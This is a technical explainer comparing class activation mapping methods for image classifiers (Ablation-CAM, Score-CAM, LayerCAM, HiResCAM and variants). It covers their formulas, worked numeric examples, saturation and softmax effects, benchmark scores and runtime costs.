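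The sign of a class score may mean very little. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points out that adding the same constant to every class score leaves all the confidences unchanged. Subtracting a large constant would therefore give an equivalent classifier whose Ablation-CAM weights all have the opposite sign. In networks that use a separate sigmoid for each class, the score is negative whenever the confidence is below 50 per cent. A copy of the pytorch-grad-cam library on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, divides by the original score without checking its sign. Leaving out the division would avoid the problem.

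### Channels that back each other up

A small invented network shows where ablation improves on the gradient and what it still misses. The network has two channels with one activation each, a and b, both equal to 1. Its output is sigmoid(4a + 4b), where the sigmoid function turns a score x into a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| State of the network | Score, 4a + 4b | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
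| Both channels present | 8 | 0.9997 | |
| Channel a removed | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Channel b removed | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The gradient for a is 0.0013, so removing a would lower the output by 0.0013 if the output changed linearly. The actual fall is 0.018, about 13 times as large. Ablation is therefore more accurate than the gradient, but it is still far off. Removing both channels lowers the output by 0.50, while the separate falls add up to 0.035, or 7 per cent of that. The separate falls are small because either channel alone keeps the output at 0.98. If b has already been removed, removing a lowers the output by 0.48.

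Redundancy can also hide a channel's contribution completely. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes an output that equals the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero.

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) criticizes Ablation-CAM because its weights do not add up to the total change in score when all the channels are removed. This matters for a heatmap only when some channels are undercounted by a larger factor than others, which redundancy usually causes. The example from Shrikumar and colleagues shows this if we add a third channel, making the class score min(a + b, 1) + 0.5c, and set all three activations to 1. Together, a and b supply two thirds of the score of 1.5. Removing either one changes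 nothing, while removing c lowers the score by 0.5, so the heatmap shows only c. Grad-CAM's heatmap also shows only c, because the gradients for a and b are zero.

Ablation can also overcount contributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) warned in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that the change in score depends on whether a feature can substitute for the others or only works together with them. For example, if the score is the smaller of two channel values, a and b, and both are 1, removing either channel lowers the score to 0. The two drops add up to 2, twice the original score.

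Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, found groups of channels in VGG-16 that respond to the same image regions, and argued that removing only one of them may barely change the score. For each channel, they removed the most similar 5 per cent of channels together, about 26 of the 512, and combined the resulting drop in score with Grad-CAM's weights. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, this combined method scored 0.438 on a masking test (higher is better), compared with 0.418 when it removed channels one at a time. But ordinary Ablation-CAM, which doesn't use the gradient weights, scored 0.449 on the same test. Removing groups therefore improved the combined method, but the experiment does not show that it improves Ablation-CAM.

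### Saturated outputs on Pascal VOC

Desai and Ramaswamy demonstrated the saturation problem with a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 everyday categories. A photograph can belong to several categories, so each category has its own sigmoid output. They took validation images with a saturated output and drew Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM maps for that output.

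Four of the five examples in Desai and Ramaswamy's supplement contain two classes: a person with a bottle, a person with a dining table, a horse with a person, and a bicycle with a person. In these four, Grad-CAM's map for one class also highlighted regions of the other. The fifth example shows a sheep, and Desai and Ramaswamy judged that saturation had made Grad-CAM's map worse. The examples were selected, so they do not show how often Grad-CAM fails on saturated outputs.

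The sigmoid is also an unlikely cause of the failures. For an output $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(y^c)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

With a score of 8, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0003. It makes every gradient tiny, but it is the same for every channel and position, so it cancels when software rescales the map. In the two-channel example, both gradients are 0.0013 with the sigmoid and 4 without it, and the heatmap is the same either way. Extreme saturation is the exception, because in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic a score of 18 gives a confidence of exactly 1, which makes the factor zero and the map blank. Otherwise, the reason a map for "person" spreads to a dining table must lie in the layers below the sigmoid.

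Measuring ablation at a saturated output exaggerates the relative differences between channels. With a score of 8, removing a channel that contributes 4 points lowers the output 31 times as much as removing one that contributes 1 point. Measuring the drop in the class score instead keeps the ratio at 4.

Softmax behaves a little differently because each confidence depends on every class score. Some software computes Grad-CAM from the confidences, as Lerma and Lucas note. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows how the two maps are related before the final ReLU:

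$$E^{\text{post}}_c = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left(E^{\text{pre}}_c - E^{\text{pre}}_k\right)$$

Here $E^{\text{pre}}_k$ is Grad-CAM's map for the score of class k, and $E^{\text{post}}_c$ is its map for the confidence in class c. As $p^c$ approaches 1, the other confidences shrink and the whole map becomes faint, but rescaling again corrects this. The difference that remains is that the other classes' maps are subtracted, which can be useful because it removes regions that belong to another class.

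### Saturation before softmax

Saturation can still occur inside the network when class scores are used. Sundararajan and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet by brightening thirty photographs step by step from black to normal. For most of them, the confidence levelled off at about a fifth of normal brightness. The class scores before softmax and the outputs of intermediate layers also levelled off.

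*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in three ImageNet networks. On average, the class score completed 90 per cent of its total change by 28 per cent of normal brightness in Inception-v3, 38 per cent in ResNet-50 and 49 per cent in VGG-19. Saturation before softmax is therefore common. In these networks, the gradients stayed well above zero after the score levelled off, but they were noisier and worse at predicting which pixels the network needed.

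Both studies used gradients with respect to pixels, which pass through the entire network. Grad-CAM's gradients at the last convolutional layer pass through only the few layers above it, so saturation has fewer places to occur. XGrad-CAM, from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), provides indirect evidence about those layers. It averages gradients as Grad-CAM does but weights each position in proportion to its activation. On the masking test by Li and colleagues, it scored 0.439 on VGG-16, between Grad-CAM's 0.424 and Ablation-CAM's 0.449. Reweighting the gradients therefore closed more than half of the gap, which would have been impossible if saturation had reduced them to zero. At this depth, at least part of Grad-CAM's error seems to come from weighting all positions equally.

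Desai and Ramaswamy's second explanation fits this result better than saturation does. They observed that in networks with fully connected layers, Grad-CAM's gradients lose the channel's spatial pattern. The plain average gives positions where the channel is inactive the same weight as those where it is active. Suppose a channel on a 2 by 2 grid has an activation of 4 at one position, where the gradient is 0.4, and zeros at the other three, where the gradients are −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM ignores the channel. But removing it lowers the class score by 1.6, if the score changes linearly over that range. The other three positions don't contribute to the drop because their activations are already zero.

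This also explains their finding that the two methods performed almost equally on ResNet-50, which uses global average pooling. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues that averaging the gradients blurs out differences in their size and sign between positions, and proposes skipping the average. Ablation-CAM gives each channel a better overall weight, but it still multiplies the channel by one number, so its heatmap also leaves out those differences.

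### The cost of one pass per channel

The extra pass for every channel makes Ablation-CAM slow. In *Cluster-CAM*, Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023) found that with 256 channels, Ablation-CAM took 28 times as long as Grad-CAM and about half as long as Score-CAM.

Ablation-CAM runs faster if the software stores the layer's channels and restarts from them each time, instead of repeating the full pass. In VGG-16, the layers after the last convolution do less than 1 per cent of the multiplications in a full pass, so the 512 partial passes for that layer require about as much arithmetic as four full ones. The pytorch-grad-cam code on Hugging Face does this only for the block of layers that the user selects and reruns any layers before that block, so selecting VGG's whole convolutional part as one block is much faster than selecting only its last layer.

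The code also processes 32 ablated versions at a time, which reduces the 512 runs to 16 batches. An experimental setting ablates only some of the channels and gives the others a weight of zero. This shortcut is exact for a channel whose activations are zero everywhere, because removing it cannot change the score.

Handling channels in groups can save more time if there are fewer groups than channels. Li and colleagues form a separate group around every channel, so their grouping doesn't reduce the computation. Feng and colleagues sorted the channels into six clusters and needed only six passes, but they masked the image with each cluster's average instead of ablating channels. Their method took about a sixth of Ablation-CAM's time, although its heatmaps changed noticeably with the number of clusters.

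## Score-CAM: using each channel as a mask on the image

Score-CAM blanks out most of the image, leaving visible only the region where one channel is active, and weights the channel by the network's response. Like Ablation-CAM, which removes one channel at a time from inside the network, it bases each weight on a measured change in the output, but it produces that change by altering the image's pixels.

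### False confidence

Wang and colleagues designed Score-CAM to address a problem they called false confidence. In their example, the channel covering an animal's head had the largest Grad-CAM weight of three (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021), but raised the score least when only its region was visible. They suspected that this happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions and because gradients can vanish inside the network.

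Wang and colleagues compared only the channels' weights, which is a little unfair to Grad-CAM because it multiplies each weight by the channel's activations. A channel with a weight of 0.035 and a highest activation of 2 adds at most 0.07 to the heatmap, while one with a weight of 0.021 and a highest activation of 10 adds up to 0.21. Their example therefore does not show that the heatmap ranked the regions wrongly.

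Showing one region alone also tests the pixels more than the channel. The pixels of the head activate many channels, and the score for the masked image reflects all of them. The size of the region matters too, because a channel that is active over half the photograph lets that half through, including things the channel does not respond to.

Even as a test of regions, isolation underrates those that raise the score only in combination. Suppose the class score is the smaller of two values, a response to the head and a response to the body, and both are 1. If only one region is visible, the response to the other falls to zero, and so does the score. Both regions then appear to contribute nothing, although the score depends on both. This may have happened with the head in Wang and colleagues' photograph.

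Isolating channels works better than removing them when one piece of evidence can replace another. In the earlier example with the score min(a + b, 1) + 0.5c and all three activations at 1, removing either a or b left the score unchanged, so Ablation-CAM's heatmap showed only c. If each mask instead keeps one activation and sets the other two to zero, the scores are 1 for a, 1 for b and 0.5 for c, which is a sensible ranking. The same reasoning applies to photographs with several objects of one class, since a mask that shows only one of two dogs still gives a high score for "dog". In a picture that Wang and colleagues chose to illustrate this, Grad-CAM highlighted one object, while Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM highlighted them all.

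### From channel to weight

Score-CAM computes its heatmap in these steps:

1. Run the network on the image and store the channels of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge channel k to the size of the image.
3. Rescale the enlarged channel so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The result is a mask.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel.
5. Run the whole network on the masked image and record the output for class c.
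6. Subtract the output for a baseline image that contains nothing.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every channel, then apply a softmax across the channels to turn the results into weights that add up to 1.
8. Multiply the original channels by their weights, add them up and apply a ReLU.

In symbols, with X for the image, $X_b$ for the baseline image, U for the enlargement, ∘ for multiplication pixel by pixel and $f^c$ for the network's output for class c:

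$$H^k = \frac{U(A^k) - \min U(A^k)}{\max U(A^k) - \min U(A^k)}, \qquad C_k = f^c(X \circ H^k) - f^c(X_b), \qquad w^c_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_m \exp(C_m)}$$

If an enlarged channel runs from 0 to 8, a pixel where it equals 2 gets a mask value of 0.25. Wang and colleagues set the baseline to zero, which represents a dull grey instead of black because they had already subtracted ImageNet's average colour from every pixel. The pixel in this example therefore keeps a quarter of its difference from that grey.

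If a channel is zero everywhere, its range is also zero, so the division in step 3 becomes 0/0. InterpretDL, an explanation library for the PaddlePaddle framework, leaves such a channel unchanged, which is harmless because the channel adds nothing to the map. The copy of pytorch-grad-cam on Hugging Face divides without checking, so the undefined value passes through the network into the softmax and makes the weight of every channel undefined.

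### What the softmax does to the weights

Subtracting the baseline output in step 6 has no effect on the weights, because the baseline is the same for every channel and softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. The heatmap is therefore the same in TorchCAM, a PyTorch library of class activation methods that subtracts the output for the original image instead, and in pytorch-grad-cam, which subtracts nothing.

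After the softmax, the weights therefore no longer show whether a region raises the score above that of a blank image, which was the purpose of the baseline. A channel gets a positive weight even if its masked image scores below the baseline, so no channel can count against the class. As in Grad-CAM++, which keeps only positive gradients, a channel that responds to cats' ears can't darken the cat's head in a heatmap for "dog".

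How strongly the weights differ depends on what goes into the softmax. Suppose that three masked images give class scores of 12, 8 and 5, and that the corresponding confidences are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0:

| How the software computes the weights | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence used directly | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Softmax across channels, applied to the confidences | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
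| Softmax across channels, applied to the class scores | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

When the softmax is applied to confidences, the weights are nearly equal. Two confidences can differ by at most 1, so no channel gets more than e, or about 2.7, times the weight of another. Among the 512 channels of VGG-16's last layer, a channel whose masked image reached full confidence while all the others stayed at zero would get 0.5 per cent of the total weight, and each of the others 0.2 per cent. The heatmap would look much like the sum of all the channels, which is the same for every class.

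When the softmax is applied to class scores, the heatmap looks much like a single channel's map. A channel that leads the next one by 4 points gets 55 times its weight, so the other channels contribute almost nothing. The weights also depend on the scale of the network's scores. Halving the scores from 12, 8 and 5 to 6, 4 and 2.5 keeps the channels in the same order but changes their weights from 0.98, 0.02 and 0.001 to 0.86, 0.12 and 0.03. The same halving would not change Grad-CAM's rescaled map.

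### Which output the method uses

The Score-CAM paper supports all three rows of the table. It defines f as a network that outputs probabilities, and its formal definition of the weight is the increase, without a softmax across channels. It later argues that outputs from separate passes are hard to compare before softmax, so the weight should be a "post-softmax value". In the printed algorithm, however, $f^c$ is the logit of class c, and the last step applies the softmax across channels. Combining the paper's definition of f with that last step gives the nearly flat weights of the middle row.

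Wang and colleagues showed that the choice matters. For a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network classified as a dog, weights taken before softmax produced a "tiger cat" map that covered both animals, while weights taken after softmax produced a map of the cat only. We can't tell from this example which softmax they meant, because either could have this effect. A softmax across classes lowers the confidence in "cat" whenever a mask also leaves the dog visible. A softmax across channels widens the gap between the weights of the channels that cover the cat and those of the other channels. For example, channels with scores of 12, 8 and 5 would have weights of 48, 32 and 20 per cent if weighted in proportion to their scores, but 98, 2 and 0.1 per cent after a softmax.

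On the page for their own code, Wang and colleagues list TorchCAM, pytorch-grad-cam and InterpretDL as implementations of the method. These libraries differ as follows:

| Library | Output for the masked image | What it subtracts | Softmax across channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchCAM | Class score | Class score of the original image | Yes |
| pytorch-grad-cam | Usually the class score | Nothing | Yes |
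| InterpretDL | Confidence | Nothing | No |

TorchCAM's documentation page, *Interpretability methods*, gives the formula with the score before softmax. A comment in the source code mentions softmax probabilities at that step, but the code uses the network's raw output. In pytorch-grad-cam, the user chooses the target. According to the package's page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, this is typically the network's output for one category, which for most classifiers is the class score. The package also provides a target that returns the confidence, which its examples use to evaluate heatmaps. Passing that target to Score-CAM would give the nearly flat weights.

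So InterpretDL's map can blend many channels for an image where TorchCAM's map shows mainly one. Neither library obviously departs from the paper, so two published Score-CAM results may differ because of the software used.

### Images unlike the training images

Score-CAM's masked images fade to grey outside a soft blob, unlike the ImageNet photographs the network was trained on, so the score may reflect the masking as well as the region that remains. In *Group-CAM*, Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021) objected in particular to sharp boundaries between the visible and hidden parts, because these boundaries can change the output.

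Score-CAM's masks answer this objection in part. Wang and colleagues chose values between 0 and 1 instead of a cut-out, and enlarging a coarse grid makes the transitions gradual. The image still loses most of its context, though. Zhang and colleagues filled the hidden parts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps the rough colours in place:

$$I' = I \circ M + \tilde{I} \circ (1 - M)$$

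Here $I$ is the photograph, $\tilde{I}$ the blurred copy and $M$ the mask. Their baseline is the output for the blurred copy alone. The blur makes the masked image more natural but leaves some evidence in the hidden parts, such as a green background that suggests a frog. Their method differs from Score-CAM in several other ways, so its results do not isolate the effect of the blur.

Ablation-CAM has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it sets only one of 512 channels to zero and leaves the other 511 unchanged, whereas masking most of the image changes nearly all of the channels.

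### What the mask leaves out

Rescaling removes differences in strength between channels. A channel that peaks at 0.01 and one with the same pattern that peaks at 10 produce identical masks, and so get identical weights. Weak channels still don't usually clutter the map, because Score-CAM adds up the original channels, not the masks. In this example, the weaker channel contributes a thousandth as much as the stronger one.

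This can even be an advantage over Ablation-CAM's practical form, which counts a channel's strength twice, once in the weight and once in the sum. In the earlier example, where two channels had the same trained weight and activations of 2 and 1, Ablation-CAM made the first channel four times as bright as the second. If the two masked images score the same, Score-CAM makes it twice as bright, as the original class activation map does.

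A more serious consequence is that the weight contains no information about how the later layers use the channel. In a network with global average pooling, two channels may have the same spatial pattern but trained weights of 5 and −5, so their contributions to the class score cancel. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM also cancel them in the map, and Ablation-CAM gives them weights of opposite sign. Score-CAM makes the same mask from both channels, so it gives them the same positive weight and the area appears bright in the map.

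Channels with identical patterns must be rare, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree wherever two channels largely overlap. One defense of Score-CAM is that it measures which parts of a photograph raise the score when shown to the network. A user who wants to know this may not care how the network uses each channel. On this view, the channels only supply sensible shapes for the masks.

RISE, an older method, uses the same idea. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and adds them up, weighting each by the network's confidence on the masked image. Score-CAM replaces the random masks with a few hundred that follow the network's features. It therefore tests how the whole network responds to image regions more than it describes the network's channels, and the argument that each weight shows a channel's importance does not hold.

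### A weight that resembles the test

Average drop, a standard measure of heatmap quality, multiplies the image by the heatmap and records how far the model's confidence falls. Score-CAM multiplies the image by each channel and gives more weight to the channels that keep the score high. Wang and colleagues noted the method's similarity to average drop and to the related measure of how often confidence rises. Score-CAM's good result on average drop, 31.5 per cent against Grad-CAM's 47.8, is therefore less surprising than it would be for a method based on a different principle.

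Score-CAM's resemblance to the masking test does not guarantee a good result on it. Score-CAM tests each channel alone and never tests the finished map, and masks that score well individually can score badly when summed. Feng and colleagues also provide some evidence that the resemblance matters little. On their version of the test, confidence fell by 17.9 per cent with Grad-CAM, 12.4 per cent with Ablation-CAM and 12.2 per cent with Score-CAM. Ablation-CAM therefore achieved nearly all of Score-CAM's improvement over Grad-CAM without ever masking the image.

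The objection still applies when masking is the only evidence. Any quirk in how a network responds to faded images will affect both the weights and the evaluation, so the evaluation can't reveal it. A method that searched directly for the weights that give the highest confidence on the masked image could score even better on such a test without describing more accurately how the network used the original photograph.

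### What a heatmap costs

Score-CAM needs one extra forward pass per channel, which means 512 passes for the last convolutional layer in VGG-16 and 2,048 for the last one in ResNet-50. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM need one forward pass and one backward pass that stops at the chosen layer, however many channels it has.

On VGG-16, Score-CAM does roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic as Ablation-CAM, whose 512 partial passes take about as much as four full ones. Score-CAM can't restart from stored channels, because masking the image changes the output of every layer.

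Measured times depend on the hardware and the code. The table gives milliseconds per heatmap, and the last column divides Score-CAM's time by Grad-CAM's:

| Measurement | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | LayerCAM | Ablation-CAM | Score-CAM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchCAM, ResNet-18, laptop graphics processor | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | – | 305 | 82 |
| TorchCAM, ResNet-18, laptop central processor | 41 | 42 | 41 | – | 6,797 | 167 |
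| Feng and colleagues, 256 channels, RTX 3070 | 78 | 141 | – | 2,206 | 4,647 | 60 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-50, RTX 2080 Ti | 30 | – | – | – | 2,460 | 82 |

TorchCAM's figures leave out the first forward pass. The ratios are well below the number of channels, mainly because a GPU can process many masked images at once. TorchCAM sends them through the network 32 at a time by default, which turns 512 passes into 16 batches. The ratio is twice as large on a CPU, which has less capacity for parallel work.

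Feng and colleagues' implementation of Ablation-CAM took almost half as long as Score-CAM. This is far longer than the arithmetic for VGG-16 would suggest, possibly because their code may have rerun most of the network for every channel.

Other measurements fall outside this range. For MobileNetV3-Large, a network designed for phones, TorchCAM's Score-CAM took 35 milliseconds on the graphics processor, only four times as long as Grad-CAM. At the other extreme, *Relevance CAM*, which proposes a rival method, reports an average of 16.67 seconds for Score-CAM and 0.031 seconds for its own maps.

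A few seconds hardly matter for a single photograph, but going by Zhang and colleagues' times, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take 34 hours with Score-CAM, compared with 25 minutes with Grad-CAM. Two variants that try to make Score-CAM's weights less noisy, SS-CAM and IS-CAM, take even longer. With TorchCAM's default settings and 512 channels, SS-CAM tests each mask with 35 samples of random noise, which takes 17,920 passes, and IS-CAM tests each mask at ten strengths, which takes 5,120.

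### Fewer masks

Zhang and colleagues' Group-CAM reduces the number of passes by masking the image with groups of channels. It first computes Grad-CAM's weights and splits the channels into 32 groups in the order the layer stores them, or 64 channels per group in ResNet-50. For each group, it adds up the weighted channels, sets the lowest 70 per cent of positions to zero, and rescales the result to make a mask. The group's weight is how much its mask raises the model's confidence over the blurred image. On ResNet-50, Group-CAM took 0.09 seconds per image, which is three times as long as Grad-CAM and 1/27 as long as Score-CAM.

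To get this saving, Group-CAM combines the channels within each group using gradients, which Score-CAM was meant to avoid, so a vanishing gradient can still hide a channel. It also adds up the rescaled masks instead of the original channels, so a faint group can appear as bright as a strong one. However, it doesn't apply a softmax across groups, so a group that lowers the score gets a negative weight.

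Using more than 32 groups brings little benefit. Zhang and colleagues scored maps on 5,000 ImageNet images by restoring or removing pixels in the map's order of importance and measuring how the network's confidence changed. The combined score (higher is better) was 50.5 with one group, 53.1 with four, 54.2 with 32 and 54.6 with 256. Going from 32 to 256 groups takes eight times as many masked passes and raises the score by 0.4. Separate passes for most channels seem to add little on this measure, at least when gradients have already weighted the channels within each group.

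Feng and colleagues criticised these groups as arbitrary, since neighbouring channels need not respond to similar things. Their Cluster-CAM groups similar channels together. With six clusters, it took 0.38 seconds, a twelfth of Score-CAM's time and five times Grad-CAM's. To make the final map, it takes the cluster whose masked image scored highest and subtracts the one whose masked image scored lowest, with a balance factor that the user sets.

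Cluster-CAM can therefore darken regions, which Score-CAM cannot. For a photograph of a guenon, an African monkey, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM both highlighted the face, while Cluster-CAM highlighted only the forehead. The cluster covering the face scored 0.026 when shown alone, the lowest of five. Feng and colleagues concluded that the dark face counted against "guenon", because langurs, a group of Asian monkeys, have black faces and guenons have pale hair on the forehead. But a low score for the face alone shows only that the face is not enough for the network to recognise a guenon. To test whether it counts against the class, they would have had to remove the face from the full photograph and see whether the score rose.

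## LayerCAM: a separate weight for every position

LayerCAM gives every position in a channel its own weight, unlike Grad-CAM and the other three successors. Jiang and colleagues designed it to produce usable heatmaps from the network's earlier layers, which have finer grids.

VGG-16's convolutional layers are grouped into five stages. Each position in the last stage's 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, while each position in the third stage's 56 by 56 grid corresponds to a patch of 4 by 4 pixels.

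### Why one weight per channel fails in early layers

In the last layer, a channel might respond only to dogs' heads. Multiplying the whole channel by one number loses little, because nearly all its activity relates to the same thing. In an early layer, a channel might respond to vertical edges, so it is active along both the dog's legs and the fence posts behind the dog. More activity on the legs may raise the score for "dog", while more activity on the posts may lower it or make no difference.

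Grad-CAM averages these gradients into one weight. If the average is positive, Grad-CAM highlights the fence posts along with the legs, even where the posts' gradients are negative. *MetaCAM* (2023) also describes this fault. If the gradients cancel out, Grad-CAM highlights neither. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM have the same problem because they also give the legs and posts a single weight.

Suppose a layer has one channel with two positions. The activation is 1 at both, and the gradient is +2 on the left and −2 on the right. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM's map is blank, although the left side supports the class. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the averaging as a projection onto a uniform direction. The projection keeps only the part of the gradient pattern that is the same at every position, which is zero in this example.

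### The formula

LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, after replacing negative gradients by zero, and adds up the products over the channels:

$$M^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

As in Grad-CAM++, the outer ReLU changes nothing if the channels have already passed through a ReLU. In the example above, the left gets 2 × 1 = 2 and the right gets 0, so the map shows only the left.

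Most of the class information in an early layer's map comes from the gradients. The edge channel's activations are the same whether the user asks about "dog" or "fence". Its gradients have passed back through all the later layers, so they differ between the two classes and can pick out different edges for each.

In a network with global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, all positions in a channel of the last convolutional layer have the same gradient, so separate weights make no difference. At this layer, LayerCAM's map is the original class activation map without the channels that have negative weights. Grad-CAM with clipped gradients gives the same map.

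Syed, Anderssen and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly supervised semantic segmentation for MRI*, used LayerCAM to look for freezing damage in scans of cod fillets. They describe its weight as a position's gradient minus the average gradient, with negative results set to zero. LayerCAM doesn't subtract the average; it uses the gradient itself with negative values set to zero, as TorchCAM's code does. A channel with a gradient of 2 everywhere would get a weight of 2 from LayerCAM but 0 from their description.

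### Merging maps from several layers

Maps from different layers have different grid sizes and different ranges of values, and the values from earlier layers tend to be lower. LayerCAM therefore rescales a map M before merging it with others:

$$\hat{M}^c = \tanh\Big(\frac{\gamma\, M^c}{\max M^c}\Big)$$

According to Syed and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found that $\gamma = 2$ worked best. Dividing by the maximum puts all the maps on the same scale. Tanh rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it brightens the weaker parts of a map. A position at a tenth of the maximum becomes 0.20, one at half the maximum becomes 0.76 and the maximum itself becomes 0.96. TorchCAM's code for this step computes tanh(2M) without the division, so it matches the published formula only when a map's maximum is already 1.

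LayerCAM then enlarges the rescaled maps to a common size and keeps the largest value at each position. *Zoom-CAM* (2020), an earlier method that combines several layers, also takes the maximum, because averaging made the result less crisp.

The last stage gives the object's rough location, and the earlier stages add outlines and thin parts, such as the bicycle frames that a 14 by 14 grid can miss.

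This way of merging has two drawbacks. Each map is divided by its own maximum, so a layer with hardly any evidence for the class can appear as bright as one with a lot. The merged map also keeps the largest value at each position, so background noise in any one of the early maps remains visible.

### HiResCAM: the same product without clipping

Draelos and Carin proposed a closely related method in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. HiResCAM also multiplies each activation by its own gradient, but keeps the negative gradients:

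$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

Suppose two channels contribute +3 and −3 to the class score at the same position. These contributions cancel, so HiResCAM gives the position a value of 0. LayerCAM discards the −3 before adding, so it gives the position a value of 3.

For some networks, HiResCAM's values have an exact meaning. If a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the class score is

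$$y^c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij} + b^c$$

where $w^c_{k,ij}$ is the trained weight for channel k at position (i, j) and $b^c$ is a constant called the bias. The gradient at each position is that trained weight, so $H^c_{ij}$ is exactly what the position added to the score. Over the whole grid, the values add up to the class score minus the bias.

The 2 by 2 case used earlier for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ shows how the three methods differ. The values are those before the final ReLU:

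| Position | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Top right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Bottom left | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bottom right | −0.8 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

If one linear layer produced these gradients, the class score minus the bias is 1.6, and only HiResCAM's values add up to that. LayerCAM's sum is more than twice as large because it leaves out everything that lowered the class score.

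The final ReLU, which HiResCAM also uses for display, breaks the identity too, but it removes only positions whose total is negative, such as the bottom right. Clipping the gradients also changes positions whose total is positive, such as the top right, so it can alter how they rank in brightness.

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on photographs from Pascal VOC, using two networks that each end in a single linear layer. They measured the distance between each map and the positions' true contributions. Across the 20 categories, the distance was always 0 for HiResCAM and ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM. In these networks the HiResCAM map is mathematically equal to the true contributions, so only the Grad-CAM distances are informative. Draelos and Carin did not test LayerCAM.

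HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, or the early layers of any network. In a network built from ReLUs, max pooling and linear layers, the values at any layer still add up to the score minus a remainder, but the remainder depends on the biases of all the layers above and varies from image to image. As with Grad-CAM, the individual values describe only small changes around the current activations.

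### When clipping helps

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues offer a way to compare the weights directly. If a method replaces the gradients G with weights W, its error in predicting the effect of a small change in the activations is at most the size of the change times $\lVert G - W \rVert$, the square root of the summed squared differences between G and W. HiResCAM uses the gradients unchanged, so $\lVert G - W \rVert$ is zero.

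For the channel with gradients of +2 and −2, Grad-CAM's weights are 0 and 0, at a distance of 2.8 from the gradients. LayerCAM's weights are 2 and 0, at a distance of 2. Grad-CAM is closer for a channel with a gradient of −1 everywhere, because its weight of −1 matches the gradient exactly, while LayerCAM clips the gradient to 0 and ignores the channel. Separate weights with clipping therefore suit channels whose gradients vary in sign, as one would expect of an edge detector in an early layer, better than channels that count against the class at every position.

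Clipping can also make a map look cleaner. Suppose the contributions at each position of a layer with 128 channels were pure noise, normally distributed around zero. HiResCAM's sums would also scatter around zero, so after the final ReLU half the positions would be black and the rest would vary in brightness, making the map look speckled. LayerCAM would add up only the positive contributions, so every position would get a similar value, typically within about 13 per cent of the average, and the map would look smooth.

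In a real image the channels are more active in some places than in others, so even meaningless gradients could produce a clean map of the places with the most edges. A clean map from an early layer is therefore no evidence that the layer's gradients carry information about the class. Checking that requires an experiment, such as replacing the network's parameters with random ones.

### How well the early layers work

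Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, compared three methods at three depths of a VGG-16 network. For 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they kept the half of the pixels that each map ranked highest, blurred the rest and measured the average drop in confidence, in per cent (lower is better):

| Grid of the layer | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
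|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 | 44.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 |
| 28 by 28 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 27.3 |
| 56 by 56 | 83.8 | 57.1 | 30.8 |

The drop rose by 39 points for Grad-CAM and 24 for Score-CAM from the coarsest to the finest of these grids, but by less than 7 for LayerCAM. The pattern was similar in a test that adds and removes pixels in the map's order of importance, where LayerCAM's combined score fell from 0.47 to 0.43 and Grad-CAM's from 0.29 to 0.06.

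LayerCAM does what Jiang and colleagues intended, though not perfectly. Qiu and colleagues found that its maps became noisier in earlier layers and blamed shattered gradients, a known problem in deep networks. The more layers a gradient passes back through, the more erratically it changes from one position to the next. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines several layers without using gradients, to avoid this noise.

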